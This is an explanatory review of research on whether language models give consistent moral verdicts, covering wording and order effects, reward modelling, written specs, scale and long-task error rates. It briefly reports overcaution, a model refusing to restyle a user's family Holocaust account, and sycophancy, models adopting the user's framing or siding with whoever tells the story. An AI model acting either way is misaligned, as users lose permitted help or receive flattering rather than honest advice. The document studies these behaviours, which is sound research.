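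Whether this is a fault depends on what the models were judging. His new confidence is evidence about his character, and perhaps about how he will treat her next time, but it can't change whether he was right to question her over the tea, because he had already done that. An added sentence such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" can't change that either, though other people's opinions are at least some evidence about what he did. Adding that kind of sentence raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator by 4.3 percentage points.

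A more direct test is to describe the same conflict from each side. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, ran this test on a small open model from Google's Gemma family. The model sided with the narrator in both versions 45.3% of the time. The two verdicts contradict each other if siding with the narrator means blaming the other person. If it only means the narrator did nothing wrong, both could be true, because some conflicts are nobody's fault.

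### Changing how the question is put

The format of a question has no moral content, so a verdict that changes with the format is the clearest kind of fault. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and argued that earlier conclusions about models' moral views could not be upheld. In the Gemma experiment, reversing the order of the options flipped 14.3% of verdicts on highly ambiguous dilemmas.

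Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the instructions. Moving them from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5% of verdicts on unaltered posts. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%, though some of those changes may be improvements, since the model has more opportunity to reason first. Removing the instructions changed 55%. Without them, the models often gave supportive advice instead of a judgment, and they blamed the narrator in 9.2% of responses, compared with 38.2% under the standard instructions.

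These rates come from a harder set of posts than the rates for altered stories, which may partly explain why they look worse. The researchers chose equal numbers of posts for each of the four verdicts, which gave extra weight to cases where everyone or no one was at fault, and verdicts on those cases flip most easily. The 55% also includes errors in sorting free-form advice into categories. Two people who sorted a sample of the advice agreed only 66% of the time.

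Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated several effects of format, using 20 dilemmas, ten frontier models and 1.35 million trials. The basic method is to ask whether the model approves of an act and, separately, whether it opposes it. For the gambling debts, let p₁ be the probability that the model favours telling the friend when "yes" means telling her, and p₂ the probability when "no" means telling her. Then

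stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1

bias = p₁ − p₂

Suppose the model says "yes" 10% of the time when asked if it approves of telling her, and 20% of the time when asked if it opposes telling her. Then p₁ is 0.1 and p₂ is 0.8. Its stance is −0.1, which is nearly neutral, but its bias is −0.7, which is a strong tendency to answer "no" to either question.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking turned off had a bias of −0.91, close to the largest possible. By swapping the order in which "yes" and "no" appeared, Huang traced −0.70 of this to the word "no" and −0.21 to a tendency to choose whichever answer came last. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased at −0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether approval or opposition. This tendency measured +0.42, the largest of its kind in the study, and an ordinary yes-or-no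 test can miss it completely. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted which biases it had.

The biases were strongest in close cases. Huang describes this with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here p is the probability that the model favours the act, and θ is its stance, from −1 to 1, estimated from the model's numerical ratings of the two options. The number m is how far the format pushes the model, with a plus sign for one form of the question and a minus sign for the other, and s is how gradually its verdict changes as its stance does. Take m = 0.2 and s = 0.2. If the reasons are evenly balanced (θ = 0), the model favours the act 73% of the time under one form and 27% under the other. If its stance is firm (θ = 0.8), the figures are 99% and 95%. The format pushes the model equally far in both cases, so a benchmark full of easy dilemmas will make almost any model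 look consistent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva saw a similar pattern when they altered posts: verdicts flipped most often where the model's verdicts had already varied between runs.

When Huang let models answer in free text, 97.5% of answers clearly took a side. These decisions closely matched the models' numerical ratings (typical correlation 0.87). Most models' judgments of each dilemma therefore seem fairly stable, though forcing a yes or no can distort them. People chatting with an assistant mostly get free text, so the yes-or-no results probably exaggerate the inconsistency they will see. Those results matter more where software acts on a one-word answer, as in content moderation.

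### Holding the ethical theory fixed

The most alarming figure in this literature is a contradiction rate of up to 78%, from Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*. They wanted to know whether a model can apply one ethical theory consistently, leaving aside whether it picks the right theory. They used three:

- **Deontology** judges an act by rules and duties.
- **Utilitarianism** judges it by its consequences for everyone's well-being.
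- **Virtue ethics** judges it by the character it expresses.

Nokhiz and colleagues used four scenarios. In one, a woman with dementia is in her last days and wakes each morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago. Her child tells her he is at the grocery store. For each scenario, they wrote three questions that reflected each of the three theories without naming it, for a total of 36 prompts. Each of three models answered every prompt once.

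AI agents and human annotators then translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. If O(A) means that A is obligatory and P(A) that it is permitted, then

O(A) = not P(not A)

An answer that contains O(tell her) therefore contradicts one that contains P(not tell her). In a scenario about library funding, one of Llama's answers included a duty to share money evenly between branches, and another included the claim that favouring the busy branches could be justified. Even this example is debatable, because the second answer presented the case for the busy branches as a utilitarian view and recommended serving every branch.

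The 78% comes from the deontological questions about the mother with dementia. Each of three models gave three answers, which makes three pairs per model and nine in total. Nokhiz and colleagues found conflicts in seven of the nine. Across all scenarios and theories, their tables add up to 19 conflicting pairs out of 108, or 18%.

The questions about the mother also differed in more than wording. One included the claim that lying to her violates a universal duty to tell the truth, followed by "Is this morally correct?" Another included the claim that telling her the truth puts a rule above protecting a vulnerable person, followed by the same question. The first is about lying and the second about telling the truth, so a consistent person would often answer them differently. Each also stresses the objection to the act it describes, which invites the model to agree with it.

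At least one of the seven conflicts isn't a logical contradiction, because both answers can be true together. Llama said in one answer that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and in another that it depends on weighing honesty against harm and long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues counted this as a conflict because the two conditions don't mean the same thing, but neither answer firmly recommended lying or telling the truth.

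The study is evidence that small models sometimes give conflicting moral advice when a question stresses a different duty or virtue, but it can't show how scaling affects consistency. Mistral-7B, the smallest model, did best, with conflicts in 4 of its 36 pairs, compared with 5 for GPT-OSS-20B and 10 for Llama-3.1-8B. With so few pairs, the gap between Mistral and GPT-OSS means little. The models also come from different developers and differ in training as well as size, and all three are far smaller than a frontier model. Because the study used only one answer per prompt, it can't show how many conflicts would have appeared if the same question had been asked twice.

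### Does thinking first help?

Madur compared each of the five models with its thinking mode off and on. This isolates the effect of thinking better than comparing different models would, because the parameters stay the same. Thinking changed the verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini and up to 9% for Qwen. The models also had to name the ethical theory behind each verdict. That label changed more often, on 9% to 19% of scenarios, so a model can evidently keep its verdict while changing its stated reasons.

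Thinking may make models treat different groups of people more equally. Ten of Madur's cases came in three variants that differed in a detail such as a person's race, religion, age or criminal record. With thinking off, DeepSeek's verdicts differed between variants in three of the ten cases, GPT-5.5's and Qwen's in two, and Claude's and Gemini's in one. With thinking on, each model's verdicts differed in one case. The improvement is at most two cases per model, and not every difference is a fault. A fraud conviction may be relevant to whether someone should be hired as a treasurer, whereas race is irrelevant to whether someone deserves help.

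Thinking made the models agree somewhat more on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed, raising the average number of agreeing pairs of models from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. But it also introduced a dissenting verdict into four scenarios that had been unanimous. The amount of thinking varied widely, from an average of 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen.

Other experiments with reasoning also had mixed results. Huang found that reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's yes-or-no bias by 0.70. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it nearly eliminated the bias towards the last answer but not the bias towards a particular word. Four older reasoning models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still flipped 19.4% of their verdicts on the harder set of posts.

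Some of the agreement in Madur's study may come from memorisation, because trolley problems and other classic dilemmas appear often in the training data. They are also easy to recognise as tests, so a model may respond to them differently than it would to dilemmas in ordinary use.

### Are people more consistent?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, and asked them again about a week later. They changed the characters' names the second time, so the study was also a mild test of rewording. On average, 14% of judgments moved from one side of the scale to the other, and 54% of participants reversed at least one judgment.

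Few of these changes seem to have come from reflection. In a third round, people who had changed their judgment of a dilemma were more likely to change it again, which suggests they were wavering. Only about a fifth of the reversals came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas.

On this evidence, recent models are at least as steady as people when a case is repeated or lightly reworded. The comparison is rough, because the dilemmas differed and people's mood and attention vary over a week, while a model's parameters stay fixed. Still, a flip rate of a few per cent doesn't show that models are less consistent than people.

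A model's judgment of a case can also depend on how the question is worded. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. Their first study used 13 moral dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. They also tended to answer "no" even when the question was rephrased so that "no" recommended the opposite course. The human participants did not show this second bias, and in the preprint GPT-4o was the only model without it. A second study with 474 new participants and a third with everyday conflicts from Reddit found both biases in the models.

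A preference for inaction can be consistent. Many people believe that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and someone who holds that view will favour inaction in case after case. Nobody has a comparable reason to base a decision about telling a friend of her fiancé's debts on a preference for answering "no". People's answers show that this bias is avoidable, and at least one language model has come close to avoiding it. In Huang's experiment, Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting had only small biases of every kind. However, its verdicts switched so abruptly from one side to the other (s = 0.03) that Huang could only roughly estimate how much the format affects them.

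## Can training make a model's ethics consistent?

One argument for a ceiling on ethical consistency is that the people whose ratings are used in RLHF disagree about right and wrong, so a model that learns from their preferences can't acquire one coherent ethics, however large it is. The mathematics of the reward model supports part of this argument, because fitting rewards to people's preferences can erase a moral disagreement. But erasing a disagreement doesn't necessarily make the model incoherent.

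### How a reward model handles disagreement

Reward models commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = s(r(a) − r(b)), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the rewards for two replies to the same prompt, and s is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one reply's reward is 0.85 higher, its chance is 70%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

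Suppose three raters rank three replies to the man who knows about the gambling debts:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Tell her | Urge him to confess | Keep quiet |
| Ben | Urge him to confess | Keep quiet | Tell her |
| Cara | Keep quiet | Tell her | Urge him to confess |

Ann and Cara would rather tell her than urge him to confess. Ann and Ben would rather urge him to confess than keep quiet. Ben and Cara would rather keep quiet than tell her. Each rater's own ranking is coherent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

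No rewards can reproduce a circle of preferences, because each reply's reward would have to be larger than itself. At the best fit, the formula predicts the number of wins each reply actually had. Each reply won three of its six comparisons, and equal rewards predict exactly 6 × ½ = 3 wins. Unequal rewards would predict more than three wins for the top reply, so the fitted rewards are all equal. They predict an even split on pairs where the raters split two to one.

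Three raters with no preference at all would have produced the same rewards, so the rewards don't show that these raters disagreed. They also don't train the model to favor any of the three replies. The model's verdict will depend on something else, such as its pretraining text or the raters' taste in style.

Most disagreements are simpler than this and do affect the reward, but their effect can look the same as that of uncertainty. If 70% of raters prefer telling her over keeping quiet, the gap between the two rewards is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The gap would be the same if every rater found the case close and chose telling her 70% of the time. A model trained hard enough to maximize this reward will say "tell her" nearly every time in both situations, so its ethics will be coherent but will be those of the majority.

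Disagreement can still cause inconsistency when different people rate different prompts. If 60% of raters favour telling her, and a different rater judges each of two wordings of the case, the wordings get opposite labels 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A reward model that recognises both wordings as the same case will average the labels. Larger reward models may well be better at recognising this, so disagreement among raters doesn't establish a ceiling.

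### Writing the principles down

Developers don't have to settle every case by a vote of raters. They can write down principles and train the model to follow them. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. In constitutional AI, the method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, training goes roughly like this:

1. The model answers a prompt.
2. Given one of the principles, it criticises its answer and writes a better one. It then learns to give answers like the better one straight away.
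3. The model writes pairs of answers to new prompts, and a language model picks the one that fits the principles better.
4. These choices take the place of the human rankings in RLHF.

OpenAI has used a related method, deliberative alignment, for its reasoning models. The model first reasons about prompts that include the relevant rules. It then learns to recall and apply those rules when the prompt leaves them out.

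A written principle can break the circle among Ann, Ben and Cara. If the document ranks preventing serious harm above keeping a confidence, "tell her" beats "keep quiet" in every wording of the case. The raters still disagree, but the people who wrote the document have chosen between their views.

The method also needs a judge that applies the principles well. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that training on a model's own evaluations relies on good answers being easier to recognise than to write. This is often true of summaries, but less obviously true of moral dilemmas, where recognising the right answer may be most of the difficulty.

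### When written principles conflict

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for cases that model specs handle badly. They took 150,000 random pairs from a list of over 3,000 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests in which the two values in each pair conflicted. In one request, a user about to face the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs.

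Twelve models from four developers answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 of about 300,000 distinct scenarios. They often differed by developer. For instance, Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's models tended to put efficiency first. This suggests that training shapes a model's priorities, although the developers' models differ in other ways too.

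Zhang and colleagues then had three models judge whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. A majority of the judges faulted all five models in 0.7% of scenarios where the answers were similar, compared with 9.7% where they differed most. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the spec itself. For example, under the spec, models should assume that users have good intentions but also restrict dangerous information. If a request could serve either research or harm, refusing it breaks the first rule, while answering it may break the second.

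The same figure shows that such traps are fairly rare. In about nine out of ten of the most divisive scenarios, at least one of the five answers satisfied the majority of judges, so the document usually left some way to comply. There were often several. When asked for help building a self-defence weapon, all five models refused to explain homemade guns, but only some suggested safer alternatives, and the judges passed all five answers. So a model could follow the document perfectly and still treat two users in the same position quite differently.

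The judges also disagreed with one another. Any two of them gave the same verdict 68% to 77% of the time. Agreement among all three was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a rule that lets the assistant push back like a conscientious employee. Claude 4 Sonnet counted the refusal as a violation, citing a different rule that lets users transform their own material.

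If developers use models like these to score answers in training, the trained model learns the judge's interpretation of the rules along with the rules themselves. A single judge may still apply its interpretation consistently. The judges and the tested models all date from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI revises the Model Spec, so newer models may handle some of these cases better.

### Three sets of instructions in one prompt

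An assistant usually gets instructions from more than one source. The developer sets rules, the user makes a request, and an operator (a business that builds a product on the model) may add its own instructions. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's rules above the operator's instructions, and the operator's instructions above the user's.

Imagine that a mortgage broker runs an assistant on its website. These three instructions apply at once:

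- **Developer:** follow the operator's instructions, but never let them turn you against the user's basic interests.
- **Operator:** help customers finish their applications, and do not discuss reasons to delay signing.
- **User:** "I've just heard my fiancé has gambling debts. We sign on Friday and I'm barely out of hospital. Please, should I wait?"

Because the operator outranks the user, the ranking favours silence about waiting. But the developer's instructions come first, and they favour an honest answer if silence would harm her. The ranking therefore doesn't settle the case until someone decides whether silence counts as harm. One model might not mention waiting, and another might urge her to wait. A third might reply that it can't advise on this here and that she should see an independent adviser before Friday, which arguably respects all three instructions.

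Training can make a model choose the third answer reliably if the developer includes enough cases like this and the judge scores them the same way. The ranking helps when an operator's order plainly conflicts with a developer's rule, but not when two of the developer's own rules conflict, as in the cases Zhang and colleagues found, because those rules have the same rank.

### Does scale make moral views more coherent?

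In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of model size and training. Thirteen models answered six classic dilemmas under three kinds of prompt. A language model then sorted the models' reasons into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment (stage 1) to following universal principles (stage 6).

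Size accounted for only 5% of the variation in stage. The type of training had no statistically significant effect overall, though among the largest models, those trained for reasoning scored higher than those with ordinary RLHF. But even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17 out of 6, which left little room for improvement. The analysis also treats 234 results from 13 models as independent. In addition, developers don't disclose the size of models such as GPT-4o.

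A high stage of moral reasoning does not guarantee consistent verdicts, since two models can both appeal to human dignity and reach opposite conclusions. Models gave reasons at nearly the same stage in every dilemma, which Kasat and colleagues regard as a sign of rigidity, but a person who always argued from principle would do the same.

Kasat and colleagues also report that some models justified their choices with reasons from Kohlberg's stage 5 or 6 while choosing actions more typical of stage 3 or 4. This gap was smallest in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B. Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, and people at any stage can defend either choice in a dilemma, so the gap is not a worrying inconsistency. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge a further problem, that reasoning at the highest stages resembles what RLHF rewards anyway.

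The best-known evidence that coherence grows with scale comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which state of the world each model would prefer. The models had to answer A or B. The researchers asked in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

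This is close to the Bradley-Terry model. The average utility μ serves as the reward, σ measures how much the utility varies, and the cumulative normal curve Φ replaces the logistic function.

A model's preferences form a cycle if it prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples. In the most capable models, the rate was below 1%. A single set of utilities also fitted these models' choices better than it fitted the choices of weaker models.

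A model's preferences can be coherent and still repugnant. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones. They then retrained a model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, built from US census profiles. This reduced its political bias, including in situations it had not been trained on.

The main criticism is that forcing a model to choose can make weak preferences look like a firm ranking. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the high-level findings did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent. *Mind the Gap* (2026) suggests that this matters for many models. When 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so in 48% to 100% of questions about their stated preferences. However, "depends" isn't the same as indifference, and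 it may be the best answer to a moral question that leaves out the facts.

Mazeika and colleagues have a partial defence. They average over both orders of the options, so a model that always picks A when it is indifferent comes out evenly split, and their method records the two outcomes as equally good. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, also found this coherence in seven newer models. Utilities fitted to the models' forced choices predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

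Those preferences did not carry over into the models' work. Zhou and Ackerman asked for essays, translations and other writing, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. In 51.2% of comparisons, blind judges chose the piece written for an outcome the model preferred, which is no better than chance. When the prompt simply urged the model to do its best, the resulting piece won 76.8% of the time. It may be good that the models' preferences did not affect their work, since a good translator is careful regardless of who gets the prize money.

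Coherence also depends on the form of the question. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numbers, such as how much a described person would pay for a flight or a hotel. No single set of utilities could reproduce the answers. The models were estimating someone else's tastes rather than making moral judgments, so the result is only a warning against generalising from A-or-B choices.

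Even if the finding about cycles is sound, it doesn't show that scale produces consistent ethics. Mazeika and colleagues measured scale largely by scores on a knowledge test, which better training also raises. And a model can avoid cycles without basing its preferences on ethics, for example by ranking all 500 outcomes alphabetically.

A comparison within one model family is more direct. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had two Gemma models, with 4 billion and 31 billion parameters, judge which of two arguments was better, then repeated the test with the order reversed. The smaller model failed to settle on a winner in 33.5% of pairs, mostly because its choice flipped with the order. The larger model failed in 10.7%. When they did settle on a winner, the smaller and larger models agreed with human raters about equally often (78.5% and 80.4%). The larger model was much more consistent, but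 two models can't establish a trend.

### Steadier verdicts without better judgment

The same researchers then trained the smaller Gemma model to argue about ethics. They extracted 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and judged all 28 pairs itself, each in both orders. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Arguments that won more often earned more reward.

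The judge favoured words such as "must" and "should", and the model learned to give firmer verdicts. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested it on new cases before and after training. They also tried giving the untrained model four selected examples in its prompt instead:

| Measure | Before training | After training | Four examples instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
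| Sides with the narrator in both versions of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

Training halved the flips, but the model still sided with whoever told the story and became more willing to accept the user's assumptions. The four examples reduced the flips further but made the model far more willing to accept those assumptions. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model under pressure to reach a verdict uses the premise in the prompt because it is the most readily available. If the man writes that telling her would obviously be a betrayal, such a model may firmly advise him not to tell her, whichever option comes first.

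The steadiness didn't extend to other tasks either. When the trained model judged pairs of arguments by other people, its choice changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. The study covers one small model and a single run of each version, so the exact figures could change. It is still good evidence that testing a model only on reordering can make its judgment look better than it is.

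### Rewarding consistency directly

That training rewarded strong arguments, and the steadier verdicts were a by-product. Pres and colleagues argue for making consistency itself the target. Instead of scoring each answer separately, as ordinary training does, they would score related answers together:

total = L + λ · average of φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

L is the ordinary training objective, x₁ and x₂ are related prompts, and y₁ and y₂ are the model's answers to them. φ is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't, and λ sets the weight given to consistency.

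Suppose one user writes "I think I should tell her" and another, with the same facts, writes "I think I should stay out of it". The model advises telling her 90% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second. The answers conflict with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the average of φ is −0.74. Training on this pair would penalise the model for following the user's opinion. The Gemma experiment included no such penalty.

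However, φ scores consistent advice the same whatever the advice is, so a model that always says "keep quiet" gets a perfect score. Pres and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest combining consistency training with ordinary training, which rewards helpful answers. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models built for the purpose. They consider it an open question whether the method would make models harmfully rigid.

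They make a fairly modest case against relying on scale. They accept that consistency might emerge from ordinary training on enough varied data, but argue that developers are running short of new text while the inconsistencies persist. In their view, training aims at the wrong target, and they propose a remedy. Their paper mainly sets out a framework, so the case for applying it to moral verdicts rests more on argument than on results.

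### Is perfect consistency desirable?

Pres and colleagues say perfect consistency isn't their goal. One reason for caution is that a model can achieve it by ignoring things that matter. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested the effect of restricting models to one ethical theory. Six OpenAI models judged 100 scenarios, reasoning in fixed steps. Their judgments matched the benchmarks' answers 60.8% of the time when they could draw on any theory and 53.4% when they were limited to one. Without the fixed steps, the restriction made almost no difference.

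The 53.4% is an average over five theories, so the best single theory may have done better. The benchmarks' answers also reflect ordinary moral opinion, which mixes theories. Still, the result fits the case of the gambling debts, where the promise, the mortgage and the friend's health all matter, and a theory that recognised only promises would miss the other two. Drawing on several theories may have a drawback, since Huang and colleagues also found that models whose reasoning moved between theories more often were easier to persuade to change their answers.

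A model can weigh several values and still judge similar cases the same way, as long as it gives the same considerations the same weight each time. That kind of consistency is worth training for, and nothing in these studies suggests training can't achieve it.

It is harder to say how far the weights should depend on the user. Pres and colleagues suggest that a model should treat people with the same declared values alike, and not impose one group's values on another where they conflict. A man who says his faith forbids breaking a confidence might then get different advice from one who puts his friend's welfare first. But the model should not change its advice merely because a user hopes to hear that silence is fine. In practice, a user's values and wishes can be hard to tell apart, because people often present what they want to do as a principle.

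Giving everyone the same verdict can also spread a mistake. A human adviser who always puts promises first affects a few friends, but a popular assistant with the same habit would give that advice to everyone who asks. On questions where thoughtful people disagree, a developer could instead train the model to explain the conflict in the same way to every user and to estimate how close the case is.

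## Do small errors add up until long tasks fail?

A model that handles single requests well may still fail to finish a job with hundreds of steps. In a 2023 debate, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, presented a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If every token has a small chance of causing an error the model can't recover from, a long enough answer will almost certainly fail. The same argument applies to agents, with actions in place of tokens.

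### A formula that supports both sides

Suppose each step fails independently with probability e, and a single failure ruins the task. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability

P = (1 − e)^n

and the length at which half of all attempts succeed is

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e)

| Error rate per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
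|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 | 100 |

For any fixed error rate per step, the chance of success falls exponentially as tasks get longer, as LeCun argues. But cutting the error rate tenfold makes the feasible task about ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues from this that short tests make progress look slower than it is. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 points to a single-step score, but it lengthens the task an agent can finish half the time from 69 steps to 693.

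The formula therefore limits task length only if the error rate has a floor, and it doesn't show that there is one. The E in the scaling law is not such a floor, because predicting "coffee" where the text has "tea" doesn't ruin a task. The rate of fatal errors per token must already be very low, since at 1% a model would get through a 1,000-token answer only about once in 23,000 attempts.

### Errors that an agent can repair

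The formula also assumes that the model never corrects itself. An agent entering a company's receipts might type 540 instead of 450, but it could find and fix the mistake by comparing its total with the bank statement. If such checks catch 90% of its errors and add none of their own, a 1% error rate effectively falls to 0.1%, and the half-success length rises from 69 steps to 693 without any change to the model.

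Checks help less when whatever caused the error also affects the check. For example, an agent that wrongly believes taxi fares don't count as travel expenses will misfile them, then approve the filing when it checks its work.

Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 with failed runs by a later model. The later model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback, as one would expect if recovery depends on noticing the mistake.

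### A long sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 40 and "chair" is −15, the total after both words is 25.

They tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result. The first-turn rate was far lower, so the models were getting worse as the task went on.

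To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. When they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which they attributed to the length of the context. This drop was smaller in larger models and almost absent in those with over 200 billion parameters. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning.

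Self-conditioning did not shrink as models got larger, and in some comparisons it grew. This may be because a model that predicts text well will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. The same ability lets a model learn from examples in a prompt, so developers would not want to simply remove it.

Reasoning did fix the problem in this experiment. With thinking turned on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a completely wrong history as after a correct one. Training for correct answers may have weakened their tendency to continue whatever came before. These models also worked out each new turn without referring back to their old answers, which may have helped, since deleting the history reduced the problem in ordinary models too. Reasoning may not help everywhere. In Laban and colleagues' conversations, early answers misled reasoning models about as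 much as they misled other models.

The researchers then gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not handle more than six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to an error rate of about 0.01% per step.

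All of these models are now old, and a few lines of code would do the sum perfectly. Real tasks also involve choosing among many actions, so success here is necessary for long work but not sufficient. The results still help distinguish between the ceiling claims. Larger models lasted many more turns, and the gains showed no sign of a plateau across the three or four sizes in each family, which is evidence against saturation. Self-conditioning looks more like the product of a wrong target, since it persisted in larger models but disappeared with a different kind of training.

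### Does each agent have a half-life?

The leading measurements of task length come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents and records how long human experts take to do the same tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding formula to METR's results, using minutes of human time instead of steps. A constant chance of failure per minute explained the results well.

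In this model, each agent has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person less than a minute. Ord saw the model's good fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, but he cautioned that other kinds of task might behave differently.

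Newer analyses fitted a more flexible curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

S(t) is the share of tasks of length t that the agent completes, and s sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant. If κ is below 1, the failure rate seems to fall as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that an analysis by Hamilton put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and near 0.37 for people. METR's original figures are consistent with the range for models. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than those on which they succeeded half the time. A constant failure rate would make the ratio 3.1, while a ratio of four to six corresponds to a κ of 0.82 to 0.63.

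With κ at 0.7, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete 16% of four-hour tasks instead of 6%, but only 82% of ten-minute tasks instead of 89%. Ord accepted the new evidence in 2026 and wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life". (The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, for a run that hasn't failed yet.)

Zhao proves that the curve can't settle the matter, because tasks differ in difficulty as well as length. Suppose half of all tasks have a 2% risk of failure per minute and the other half have none. The agent then completes 57% of 100-minute tasks and 51% of 200-minute tasks. Each task's risk stays constant, but 43% of runs fail in the first 100 minutes and only 10% of the remaining runs fail in the next 100, because most runs of the hard tasks have already failed.

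Averaging over unequal cases may also explain a mismatch in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026). The paper reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success over 8 steps and 24% over 100, but a constant 0.61 per step would give only 2% over 8 steps (0.61⁸). The projections would make sense if they averaged over agents or tasks with very different reliabilities, including a few that almost never fail. The paper also reports that the failure rate rises during a run, with success collapsing after as few as 16 steps in one experiment.

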